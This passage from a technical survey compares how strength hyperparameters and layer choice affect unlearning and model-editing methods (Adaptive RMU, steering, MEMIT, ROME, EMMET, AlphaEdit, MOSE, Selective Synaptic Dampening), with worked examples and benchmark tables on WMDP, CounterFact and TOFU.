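With 1,273 questions, the biology test has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a score of 23.7 percent is indistinguishable from guessing. At this layer, any method could lower the score by at most a few points more than RMU did.

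The gains are larger across all the layers tested. Compared with RMU, Adaptive RMU lowered average biology accuracy by a further 13.1 percent at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6 percent at layers 11 to 31, and cybersecurity accuracy by a further 3.6 and 9.6 percent. The paper's overall averages, 14.3 percent for biology and 6.6 percent for cybersecurity, give the eight early layers as much weight as the 21 later ones. Weighting every layer equally gives 14.9 and 7.9 percent.

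The later layers may work poorly despite an average gain of this size. If the 15.6 percent is in percentage points, and RMU left biology accuracy near its original 63.7 percent, Adaptive RMU would still leave it around 48 percent on average.

### Whether β = 5 carries over

The appendix gives Adaptive RMU's results at every layer from 3 to 31 for three other models. Each entry here gives biology accuracy and then MMLU accuracy, in percent:

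| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
| 13 | 26.0 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 55.9 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 20 | 31.9 / 58.2 | 60.8 / 61.9 | 45.7 / 57.6 |
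| 28 | 42.5 / 59.4 | 69.9 / 61.9 | 66.3 / 58.7 |

Layer 7 works on all three models, but many later layers do not. Of the 21 layers from 11 onward, biology accuracy fell to 40 percent or less at 12 layers in Yi-6B, 8 in Mistral-7B and 3 in Llama-3-8B. These differences remain even after scaling by the norm, which suggests that norms are not the only obstacle.

The results also vary sharply between neighbouring layers. Unlearning in Yi-6B was almost complete at layers 7 and 9 but had barely any effect at layer 8. On Mistral-7B, unlearning at layer 11 lowered the MMLU score by 23.6 points, compared with 4.2 at layer 12. One result per layer is not enough to tell how much of this variation comes from the random draw of $u$.

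The setting that suited WMDP damaged much more than the target subjects when the task changed. With the other settings unchanged, Huu-Tien and colleagues made Zephyr-7B forget economics, law or physics questions from MMLU. At layer 7, accuracy on the three subjects fell to between 23.8 and 27.0 percent, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU also fell, from 58.9 to 39.4 percent.

The opposite happened when the researchers replaced the Wikipedia text in the retain set with biology papers and code repositories that resemble the forget set but exclude the hazardous material. At most layers Adaptive RMU then did almost nothing, and at layer 7 biology accuracy was 62.6 percent. Biology accuracy fell to 28.1 percent at layer 6 and 29.6 percent at layer 10, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30 percent. The researchers attribute the difficulty to overlap between the retain and forget sets. On average,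 20.8 percent of the single words and 5.5 percent of the word pairs in the biology retain set also appeared in the forget set.

So β = 5 was too strong in one experiment and mostly ineffective in another on the same model. The formula for the target uses only the norm of the forget example, not how similar the retain set is or how strongly α protects it.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* compares it with RMU using a score that multiplies forgetting by retained MMLU performance, after correcting both for guessing where that applies. On WMDP, Adaptive RMU scored 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.29 for the original model, and it scored within 0.01 of the original on Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B. On Mistral-7B it scored 0.00, probably because MMLU accuracy fell to the guessing rate, while RMU scored 0.40. When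 the task was to remove toxic language, Adaptive RMU scored slightly below the original on all four models. The paper does not give β, so these failures may be due to the value chosen as much as to the method.

Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used Adaptive RMU in an unlearning competition and placed fourth with both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model. The task was to make the models forget invented stories, invented biographies containing phone numbers and addresses, and real documents from the training data. They tried every window of three consecutive layers in the smaller model's 16 layers and chose layers 12 to 14, counting from zero. In the larger model, which has 32 layers, they chose 24 to 26. They ran their experiments only on the smaller model, so they probably chose the larger model's layers by proportion.

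They conclude that factual details are easier to remove from later layers than from early ones. Their table gives only partial support for this:

| Layers trained | Forgetting and retention on the task | Privacy score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0.355 | 0.401 | 0.250 | 0.336 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 12 to 14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |

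Layers 5 to 7 did best on the task itself, but layers 12 to 14 won overall because of the privacy score, which measures whether an attacker can tell from the model's loss that a text was in its training data. That score falls if the loss on the forget set is too low or too high, so an intervention that is either too weak or too strong can lower it. A smaller β at layers 5 to 7 might have changed the ranking. Dosajh and Sanghi do not report β, and they searched only over layers because they regarded the strength as adaptive.

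Even where a large β works, it can reduce accuracy on questions that contain terms from the forget set. Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. The correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy on the altered questions fell by an average of 19.0 percent with RMU and 30.2 percent with Adaptive RMU, relative to the original model. At layer 7, accuracy on these questions tended to fall as c or β increased.

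Dang and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer early layers, where a lower strength is enough, but they varied strength only at layer 7. A vector of length 50 may do less damage at a layer where typical norms are 20 than at one where they are 3.

### Early layers or middle layers

Another mathematical analysis leads to different advice about the layer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, compare the gradient of an unlearning loss, $\mathcal{L}$, with the gradient of the model's ordinary prediction loss, $\mathcal{R}$, on some set of texts $D$:

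$$e = \nabla \mathcal{R}(D)^{\top}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{forget}})$$

This dot product, $e$, is called the G-effect. A small training step that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ raises the prediction loss on $D$ when $e$ is negative and lowers it when $e$ is positive. Good unlearning should therefore have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or above on everything else. Unlike a final accuracy score, the G-effect can be computed at every training step and separately for each group of layers.

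The researchers applied this to RMU's forget term on Llama-2-7B, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They set c to 0, 1 and 5 and measured the representation at layers 11, 22 and 33, the last of which is the final representation before the model computes its prediction. Layer 22 gave the best results. Layer 33 was unstable, and results at layer 11 depended heavily on c. Some settings worked against unlearning. The researchers recommend middle layers as the default.

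This conflicts less with the Zephyr-7B results than it first appears. The shallowest layer that Wang and colleagues tested in this analysis was layer 11, the first layer at which RMU failed on Zephyr-7B, so their results cannot show that layer 22 is better than layer 7. The tasks also differ, because TOFU models learn about the invented authors in a short round of fine-tuning, while knowledge of biology comes from the original training.

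A stronger disagreement concerns the size of c. In their benchmark tests, Wang and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-2-7B at layer 21 with c = 2. If norms at that layer are as large as in Zephyr-7B's later layers, a target of length 2 should be far too short to work. Yet by one of their measures, RMU removed the targeted knowledge completely.

A different definition of $u$ may explain this. Wang and colleagues describe $u$ as a vector whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, and they do not mention rescaling it to length one. In Llama-2-7B, whose representations have 4,096 entries, such a vector has a length of about 37, so with c = 2 the target would have a length of about 74. Before copying a value of c from one paper to another, it helps to check how the code scales $u$.

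The benchmark results also give little support for choosing layer 21. When the model had to forget 5 percent of the authors, a measure of how much of the original answers it could still reproduce fell from 0.77 to 0 on the forget set, but also from 0.83 to 0.13 on the authors it should have remembered, even with an added term meant to protect other knowledge. The settings chosen for Phi-1.5, a smaller model with 24 layers, were layer 9 and c = 4. Layer 9 is within the range of layer numbers that worked on Zephyr-7B, but it is proportionally deeper in Phi-1.5.

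### How probabilities change with steering strength

A more complete theory exists for activation steering, a related technique that adds a vector to a hidden representation as the model runs, without changing the weights. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the rule $h \leftarrow h + cv$, where $c$ is the strength, written α in the paper but changed here to avoid confusion with the retain weight. The vector $v$ is the average representation of texts that express a concept, such as joy, minus the average for texts that don't.

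Their theorems apply to a much simplified model. The vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token's probability depends only on whether the context belongs to the token's concept, and is higher when it does. The model has a freely chosen vector for each context and a single matrix that turns these vectors into logits. It has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

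Under these assumptions, each token $z$ has a number $M(z)$, its average log-probability in the texts that express the concept minus its average in the others. Steering then changes the probability of the token in context $x$ to

$$p_c(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, e^{cM(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid x)\, e^{cM(z')}}$$

For example, suppose the token "chair" has M = 0, "happy" has M = 1 and "joyful" has M = 2.

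| c | "chair" | "happy" | "joyful" | "happy" or "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" rises, peaks near c = 2.25 and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token behaves this way unless its M is the highest or lowest in the vocabulary. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller c than tokens inside it. The probability of the target concept as a whole always rises with c along an S-shaped curve. The peaks also depend on the starting probabilities, so the best strength varies from prompt to prompt.

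A third theorem concerns the cost. For small c, the increase in the model's average prediction loss is approximately

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \frac{c^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens likely to follow it. There is no linear term, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage.

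Real transformers also rescale the representation just before computing the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that this makes the output approach the same distribution for every prompt as c grows, and the loss levels off. Steering fails when the output no longer depends on the prompt, but RMU is meant to produce something close to this on hazardous text. The other theorems don't carry over to RMU, because its random direction represents no concept and its training changes the weights.

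The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, using 12 concepts. The loss had the predicted shape near c = 0 in all of them, although the researchers did not test the formula's coefficient. Most of the tokens they followed also rose and then fell. The S-shaped curve for whole concepts usually appeared, but results were less regular for difficult concepts such as lying. One exception arose because a judge model had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil, and a stricter prompt removed most of the irregularity.

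The main breakdown was in early layers, where token probabilities still rose and fell, but the tokens that came to dominate were less often related to the concept. RMU works best in early layers, so steering and RMU seem to need different layers. A plausible reason is that steering needs a layer where the direction already represents the concept, whereas RMU only has to disrupt later processing.

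Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength c that can be used before the output degenerates. From the values up to that maximum, the user picks the one that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in loss below a chosen limit. This still requires a search, but over a much smaller range.

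## Methods that replace a strength setting with a constraint or a formula

Another way to avoid searching for a strength is to write the balance between new and old knowledge into the equation that produces the new weights. A constraint can force part of the result to hold exactly, or a formula can compute how much to change each weight. Both approaches remove a number that the user would otherwise tune, but they often replace it with a cutoff or a stabilizing term that controls the same balance.

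### The weight in MEMIT's objective

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, separate MEMIT's objective from its way of spreading an edit over several layers. For one layer with matrix $W$, the objective is

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{k}\| \hat W k - W k \|^2 + \| \hat W K_1 - V_1 \|^2$$

The first term averages over the keys $k$ of knowledge to preserve and measures how much their outputs change. In the second term, the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and target values of the new facts. Setting the derivative to zero gives the change to the matrix:

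$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top} (\lambda C + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \quad \text{with } R = V_1 - W K_1 \text{ and } C = \mathbb{E}[k k^{\top}]$$

For a single fact with key $k$, this update closes a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the gap between the current output and the target, where $s = k^{\top} C^{-1} k$ is larger for more unusual keys. The average of $s$ over ordinary text equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With the usual $\lambda$ of 15,000, MEMIT would therefore close about half of the gap for a typical key at one layer. It would close 92 percent with a $\lambda$ of 1,500 and 10 percent with 150,000. $\lambda$ therefore acts as an intervention strength, and researchers still set it by hand.

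### Exact constraints in ROME and EMMET

Written out in full, the update that satisfies ROME's constraint, $\hat W k = v$, is

$$\Delta = (v - Wk)\, \frac{k^{\top} C^{-1}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

Multiplying $C$ by any number leaves this update unchanged, so ROME needs no weight on old knowledge. MEMIT's update approaches this one as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The two methods perform similarly on single facts. When Gupta and colleagues applied both to one layer of GPT-J, the combined scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity were identical. On Llama-2-7B, ROME generalized better (96.7 against 91.7 percent) and MEMIT was slightly more specific (82.8 against 80.8 percent).

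*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains why MEMIT gave up the exact constraint: thousands of such constraints would probably conflict or severely damage the model. Gupta and colleagues tried to keep it. Their method, EMMET, requires every new fact in a batch to hold exactly:

$$\Delta = R\, (K_1^{\top} C^{-1} K_1)^{-1} K_1^{\top} C^{-1}$$

The weight cancels here too, but the formula works only if the keys are linearly independent. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so no more than 6,400 of them can be independent, and Gupta and colleagues edited up to 10,000 facts at once. Even when the inverse exists, the matrix is often so close to singular that rounding errors become large. To stabilize the computation, they added a multiple of the identity matrix, $\varepsilon I$, to the matrix in brackets. They chose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ after trying several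 batch sizes. (The paper calls this number α.)

This small addition brings the trade-off back. If $\lambda C$ takes the place of $C$, the stabilized update simplifies to

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top} (\varepsilon \lambda C + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

which is MEMIT's update with the weight $\varepsilon\lambda$. In other words, EMMET with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is MEMIT with a tenth of the weight on old knowledge. Gupta and colleagues found that the two methods perform almost identically and reach the same peak, but that EMMET needs a larger preservation weight to get there. They attribute this to EMMET's stronger constraint. The algebra offers a simpler explanation, since the stabilizing term alone accounts for a factor of ten.

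They had also hoped that exact edits would do less damage to the rest of the model, but on Llama-2-7B, with batches of 256 facts, EMMET and MEMIT lowered performance on four language tasks by similar amounts. Their explanation is that each key is an average over several phrasings, so matching it exactly gains little.

### AlphaEdit's projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, put the constraint on the old knowledge instead. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to preserve, which they estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. An update $\Delta$ leaves the outputs for all these keys unchanged if $\Delta K_0 = 0$. To enforce this, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0 K_0^{\top}$, keeps those whose eigenvalue is zero as the columns of a matrix $U$, and forms the projection $P = UU^{\top}$. Multiplying a key by $P$ removes every component that the preserved keys use. Since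 $PK_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P) K_0 = W K_0$$

for any $\Delta$ at all. The objective no longer needs a term for preserved knowledge, so Fang and colleagues drop it along with its weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \| (W + \Delta P) K_1 - V_1 \|^2 + \| \Delta P K_p \|^2 + \| \Delta P \|^2$$

Here $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, so the middle term protects them. The last one is a ridge term, which keeps the update small and the computation stable. The solution is

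$$\Delta P = R K_1^{\top} P\, (K_p K_p^{\top} P + K_1 K_1^{\top} P + I)^{-1}$$

A two-dimensional example shows what the projection does. Suppose a layer has the single row $W = (2, 1)$ and the key to preserve is $(1, 0)$, whose output is 2. The new fact has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose output is also 2 but should become 4.

The smallest update that achieves this is $(1.2, 1.6)$, but it raises the output for the preserved key from 2 to 3.2. AlphaEdit's projection only allows changes to the second entry, because the preserved key uses only the first. Without the ridge term, the update is $(0, 2.5)$, which makes the new output $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3.5 = 4$ and keeps the output for the preserved key at 2.

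With the ridge term, the update shrinks to $(0, 0.98)$, and the new output reaches only 2.78. Keys in a real layer are much longer vectors, so the effect may be smaller there, but the weight on this term is still a strength setting. Fang and colleagues fix it at 1 in their derivation, while Suresh and Hariharan (2026) write it as an adjustable number in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

A more serious difficulty is that real data rarely leave any direction unused. Gupta and colleagues report that the matrix of preserved keys is always invertible in practice if it includes enough keys, and an invertible matrix has no eigenvalue of zero. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every eigenvalue up to $10^{-2}$ as zero. Adding a second preserved key, $(0, 0.2)$, to the example shows how much depends on this cutoff. The eigenvalues are now 1 and 0.04. The table compares AlphaEdit, without its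 ridge term, with MEMIT's formula, using $K_0K_0^{\top}$ as the matrix $C$:

| Update | New fact (target 4) | Key (1, 0) (should stay 2) | Key (0, 0.2) (should stay 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, λ = 1 | 3.88 | 2.07 | 0.66 |
| MEMIT, λ = 100 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
| AlphaEdit, cutoff 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| AlphaEdit, cutoff 0.05 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.70 |

AlphaEdit can't make the edit with the lower cutoff, while with the higher one it makes the edit completely but disturbs the second preserved key more than MEMIT does. The cutoff therefore controls the risk to old knowledge, as $\lambda$ does, but it either allows or blocks changes in each direction entirely.

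The cutoff also has no natural scale. Averaging over the 100,000 keys instead of summing them would divide every eigenvalue by 100,000, and models with longer keys have larger eigenvalues. AlphaEdit doesn't determine which layers to edit, either. Fang and colleagues kept MEMIT's layers for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and edited layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B.

Even so, moving the trade-off may have made it easier to manage. Fang and colleagues report a single cutoff for their experiments, which worked on all three models. They inserted 2,000 deliberately false statements from the CounterFact dataset in batches of 100. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit reached 98.9 percent efficacy and 67.9 percent specificity, compared with 65.7 and 51.6 percent for MEMIT. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already reached 98.6 percent efficacy, AlphaEdit mainly improved specificity, from 63.6 to 75.5 percent.

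### Thousands of successive edits

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these efficacy and specificity results closely and then continued to 10,000 edits. Each entry gives efficacy and then specificity on CounterFact, in percent:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
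| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

Both metrics compare the probabilities the model assigns to two answers, so a score near 50 suggests chance performance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that about 5,000 edits may have used up the null space, which would make sense because the space has a limited number of dimensions and each new fact takes up some of them.

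GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because 5,000 more edits should have made the shortage worse. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports no such collapse. After editing 5,000 facts in batches of ten, AlphaEdit still had a success rate of 82 percent on Llama-3-8B and 94 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. The exact point of failure is therefore uncertain.

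Suresh and Hariharan provide better evidence of gradual damage. They found that Llama-3-8B's MMLU score, measured as F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, with most of the decline after 5,000 to 7,000 edits. They also found that edited models sometimes wrote incoherent text even though their efficacy scores matched those in the original paper. They traced part of this problem to the text-generation code but could not explain the rest.

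Xu and colleagues also made 4,000 edits one at a time on Llama-3-8B. Afterward, the success rate on CounterFact was zero for ROME and MEMIT, 64 percent for EMMET and 90 percent for AlphaEdit. When editing one fact at a time, EMMET differs from ROME only in its stabilizing term, so its advantage over ROME probably comes from that term or from other settings rather than from an exact constraint. MEMIT failed in this test even though it had successfully inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch. A value of $\lambda$ that suits one large update may offer too little protection when thousands of small ones accumulate.

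Their own method, MOSE, reached 99 percent. It multiplies the matrix $W$ by an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect outputs toward their targets but cannot change their lengths. The overall size of $W$ and its condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value) therefore stay the same after any number of edits, which controls how errors accumulate. MOSE chooses the orthogonal matrix by minimizing MEMIT's objective, including $\lambda$, so the user must still set the trade-off between old and new facts.

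### Similar facts and unfamiliar architectures

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys in $K_0$. For one new fact with key $k_1$, the output for any other key $k$ changes by

$$R\, \frac{k_1^{\top} P k}{1 + k_1^{\top} P k_1}$$

The change is large if the two keys still resemble each other after the projection. CounterFact tests for this with prompts about subjects closely related to the edited one. In the reproduction, specificity on CounterFact fell by 20.5 points for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that checks unrelated facts, specificity rose by a point. AlphaEdit thus seems to protect unrelated knowledge much better than knowledge closely related to the edit.

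Similarity among the new facts themselves may matter less. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 300 facts of a single kind, and repeated this for 27 kinds. Some kinds were harder to edit than others, and all the methods they compared had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays. When they mixed two kinds, up to 700 facts in total, MEMIT scored close to the average of its results on each kind alone, so mixing made editing neither easier nor harder.

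How well the projection works also depends on the architecture. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8 percent efficacy and a loss of only four points in specificity. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy reached only 45.3 percent. They suspect the cause is the normalization step that Gemma-2 applies after each MLP block, which rescales whatever the edit adds. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that test is hard to interpret because the model ranked the false answer above the true one 46 percent of the time before any editing.

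### Selective Synaptic Dampening

In unlearning, a formula can set a separate strength for every weight. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, proposed such a method for image classifiers. It first estimates how important each weight is to a set of examples, using the average squared gradient of the loss (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix). Let $I_D$ be a weight's importance on all the training data and $I_F$ its importance on the forget set. The method changes the weight $\theta$ only if $I_F > \alpha I_D$, and then replaces it with

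$$\theta' = \min\left( \frac{\lambda I_D}{I_F},\, 1 \right) \theta$$

Here, α and λ have new meanings: α is a selection threshold, and λ controls how much of a selected weight remains. For example, suppose a weight of 0.80 has an importance of 0.02 on all the data and 0.50 on the forget set, a ratio of 25. With α = 10 and λ = 1, the method selects the weight and multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, which leaves 0.032. With α = 50, the weight stays at 0.80 because the ratio is below the threshold.

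Foster and colleagues added the gradual shrinking so that a weight just over the threshold would shrink less than one far above it. But every selected weight shrinks to less than λ/α of its original size. At α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps its full value, while one with a ratio of 10.1 loses 90 percent. The method therefore works much like deleting the weights above a threshold, and most of the tuning problem is choosing α.

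They chose α and λ with 50 runs of a Bayesian search on two of the classes to be forgotten, then reused the values elsewhere with some adjustments. For ResNet18, a small image classifier, they used α = 10 and λ = 1 on the CIFAR image datasets, but α = 50 and λ = 0.1 on faces, which resemble one another more. For a Vision Transformer, they used α = 5 to forget whole classes and α = 25 to forget subclasses. These values of α span a much narrower range than the steering coefficients selected for RMU.

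With suitable values, the method removed rockets, one of 100 classes, from what ResNet18 could recognize. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9 percent to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3 to 74.5 percent. The method changed only 1.7 percent of the weights and took two minutes, compared with 30 for retraining.

Reusing the values is less reliable. In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) tested α = 10 and λ = 1 on more classes. The values were too aggressive when ResNet18 had to forget the class "baby". Its accuracy on the other classes fell to 44.1 percent, compared with 73.1 percent for a model retrained without that class. The same values were too weak to make the Vision Transformer forget the lamp class from the same dataset, and it still recognized lamps 36.9 percent of the time.

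The main purpose of the 2024 paper was to remove the need for labels. It measures importance by how strongly a weight affects the squared length of the model's output, so it doesn't need the correct answers. The user still chooses α and λ. With λ = 1, the results for rockets on ResNet18 were:

| α | Accuracy on other classes (%) | Accuracy on rockets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 0.0 |
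| 10 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 76.3 | 71.9 |

Any value from 5 to 25 works about equally well, so a rough guess would be enough for this class. Outside that range, the method either ruins the model or makes it forget very little.

*Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024) presents a version meant to remove the manual choice of α and λ. It addresses a different task, undoing the effect of wrong entries in the training data. With errors in 1 percent of the data, the adaptive method raised the accuracy of the largest of three networks from 86.00 to 86.61 percent, close to the 86.77 percent achieved by retraining on clean data. For the smallest network, it recovered only about a quarter of the possible gain. With errors in 0.25 percent of the data, it barely changed the accuracy of any network. These results show that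 automatic settings can help, but without a comparison to hand-tuned values, we can't tell how much performance is lost by automating the choice.

None of these three papers reports results on language models, but Li and colleagues used the original method as a baseline for WMDP. It removed less hazardous knowledge than RMU and did more harm to general performance. The formula also needs each weight's importance on all the training data, which few language model developers publish. Users therefore have to choose a substitute text, and that choice affects which weights cross the threshold.

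## Layer sweeps in model editing and what predicts the best layer

AlphaEdit and EMMET compute the change to a layer's weight matrix but don't determine which layer to edit. Most editing papers take their layers from ROME and MEMIT, and Meng and colleagues justified those layers with causal tracing. Other researchers have since tested that justification by editing the same facts at many layers. Their sweeps suggest that causal tracing poorly predicts where an edit will succeed, and that many layers work about equally well for a single edit.

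### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing estimates how much each hidden representation helps the model recall one fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the representation of every token at every layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
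2. Add random noise to the input vectors of the tokens that name the subject, and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token and one layer, put back the representation stored in step 1. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, and repeat for every token and layer.

The tracing effect is the recovered share of the lost probability:

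$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring one representation raised the probability to 0.60, its effect would be 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65. Restoring several neighbouring layers at once gives larger effects, so researchers usually restore five or ten together. This makes the effect harder to attribute to a single layer, because a score for layer 6 with a window of five covers layers 4 to 8.

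Meng and colleagues averaged tracing effects over many facts. The largest effects in the MLP blocks came from early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They therefore edited layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers with ROME and layers 4 to 9 with MEMIT. (These numbers count from one. Counting from zero, MEMIT's layers are 3 to 8.)

This reasoning has two weak points, because an average over facts may not describe each fact, and a layer that carries information may not be the best place to change it. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, the tracing effect for many of them was largest outside the range of layers that MEMIT edits, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME and MEMIT still edit such facts successfully.

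### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase and colleagues used the 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They edited each fact separately at nine layers, from the first to the last, and compared each edit's success with the fact's tracing effect at that layer. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90.

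Edits generally did not work better on facts with a larger tracing effect at the edited layer, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. For ROME at layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

The researchers then used regression to measure how much of the variance in ROME's rewrite score each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance only to 94.8 percent.

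ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, where the size of the regression errors implies an average close to zero. Most of the variance therefore comes from the difference between the last layer and all the others, so the figure of 94.7 percent does not show that ROME needs a carefully chosen layer. Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing results to predict.

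Paraphrased prompts give a fairer test because their scores have more room to vary. For ROME, the layer explained 27.9 percent of the variance in paraphrase scores, tracing explained 0.1 percent, and both together explained 30.3 percent. Tracing therefore adds 2.4 points to what the layer explains, which is small but statistically significant. For side effects on similar subjects, the layer explained only 1.1 percent of the variance, and both together explained 1.5 percent.

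Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing should be most informative for these facts, but it added only 0.2 points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, the ZsRE questions, and a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

They also measured whether an edit damages the model's general description of the subject, for instance by making it treat an island as a university campus. Later layers mostly did better on this measure, while earlier layers did better on the others. Including this measure in the average score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best ones slightly toward the middle of the network. The best layer therefore depends partly on which side effects are included in the selection criterion.

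### Five kinds of edit

Replacing a fact may be too different from what tracing measures, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, some of them closer to tracing. The table describes each task for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Each entry gives the percentage of variance in rewrite score explained by the layer, by tracing, and by both. The fine-tuning method limits how much any weight can change.

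| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 94.7 / 1.6 / 94.8 | 77.5 / 5.5 / 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer to the noisy prompt more likely | 29.4 / 1.7 / 31.0 | 75.1 / 4.5 / 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7 / 1.9 / 85.8 | 69.8 / 2.5 / 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0 / 2.0 / 88.0 | 42.4 / 1.0 / 43.6 |
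| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy | 42.2 / 0.4 / 42.5 | 63.4 / 10.0 / 66.6 |

The researchers also tested MEMIT and fine-tuning at a single layer. Across all 20 combinations of task and method, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. For fact erasure, the task closest to unlearning, tracing added at most 0.3 points.

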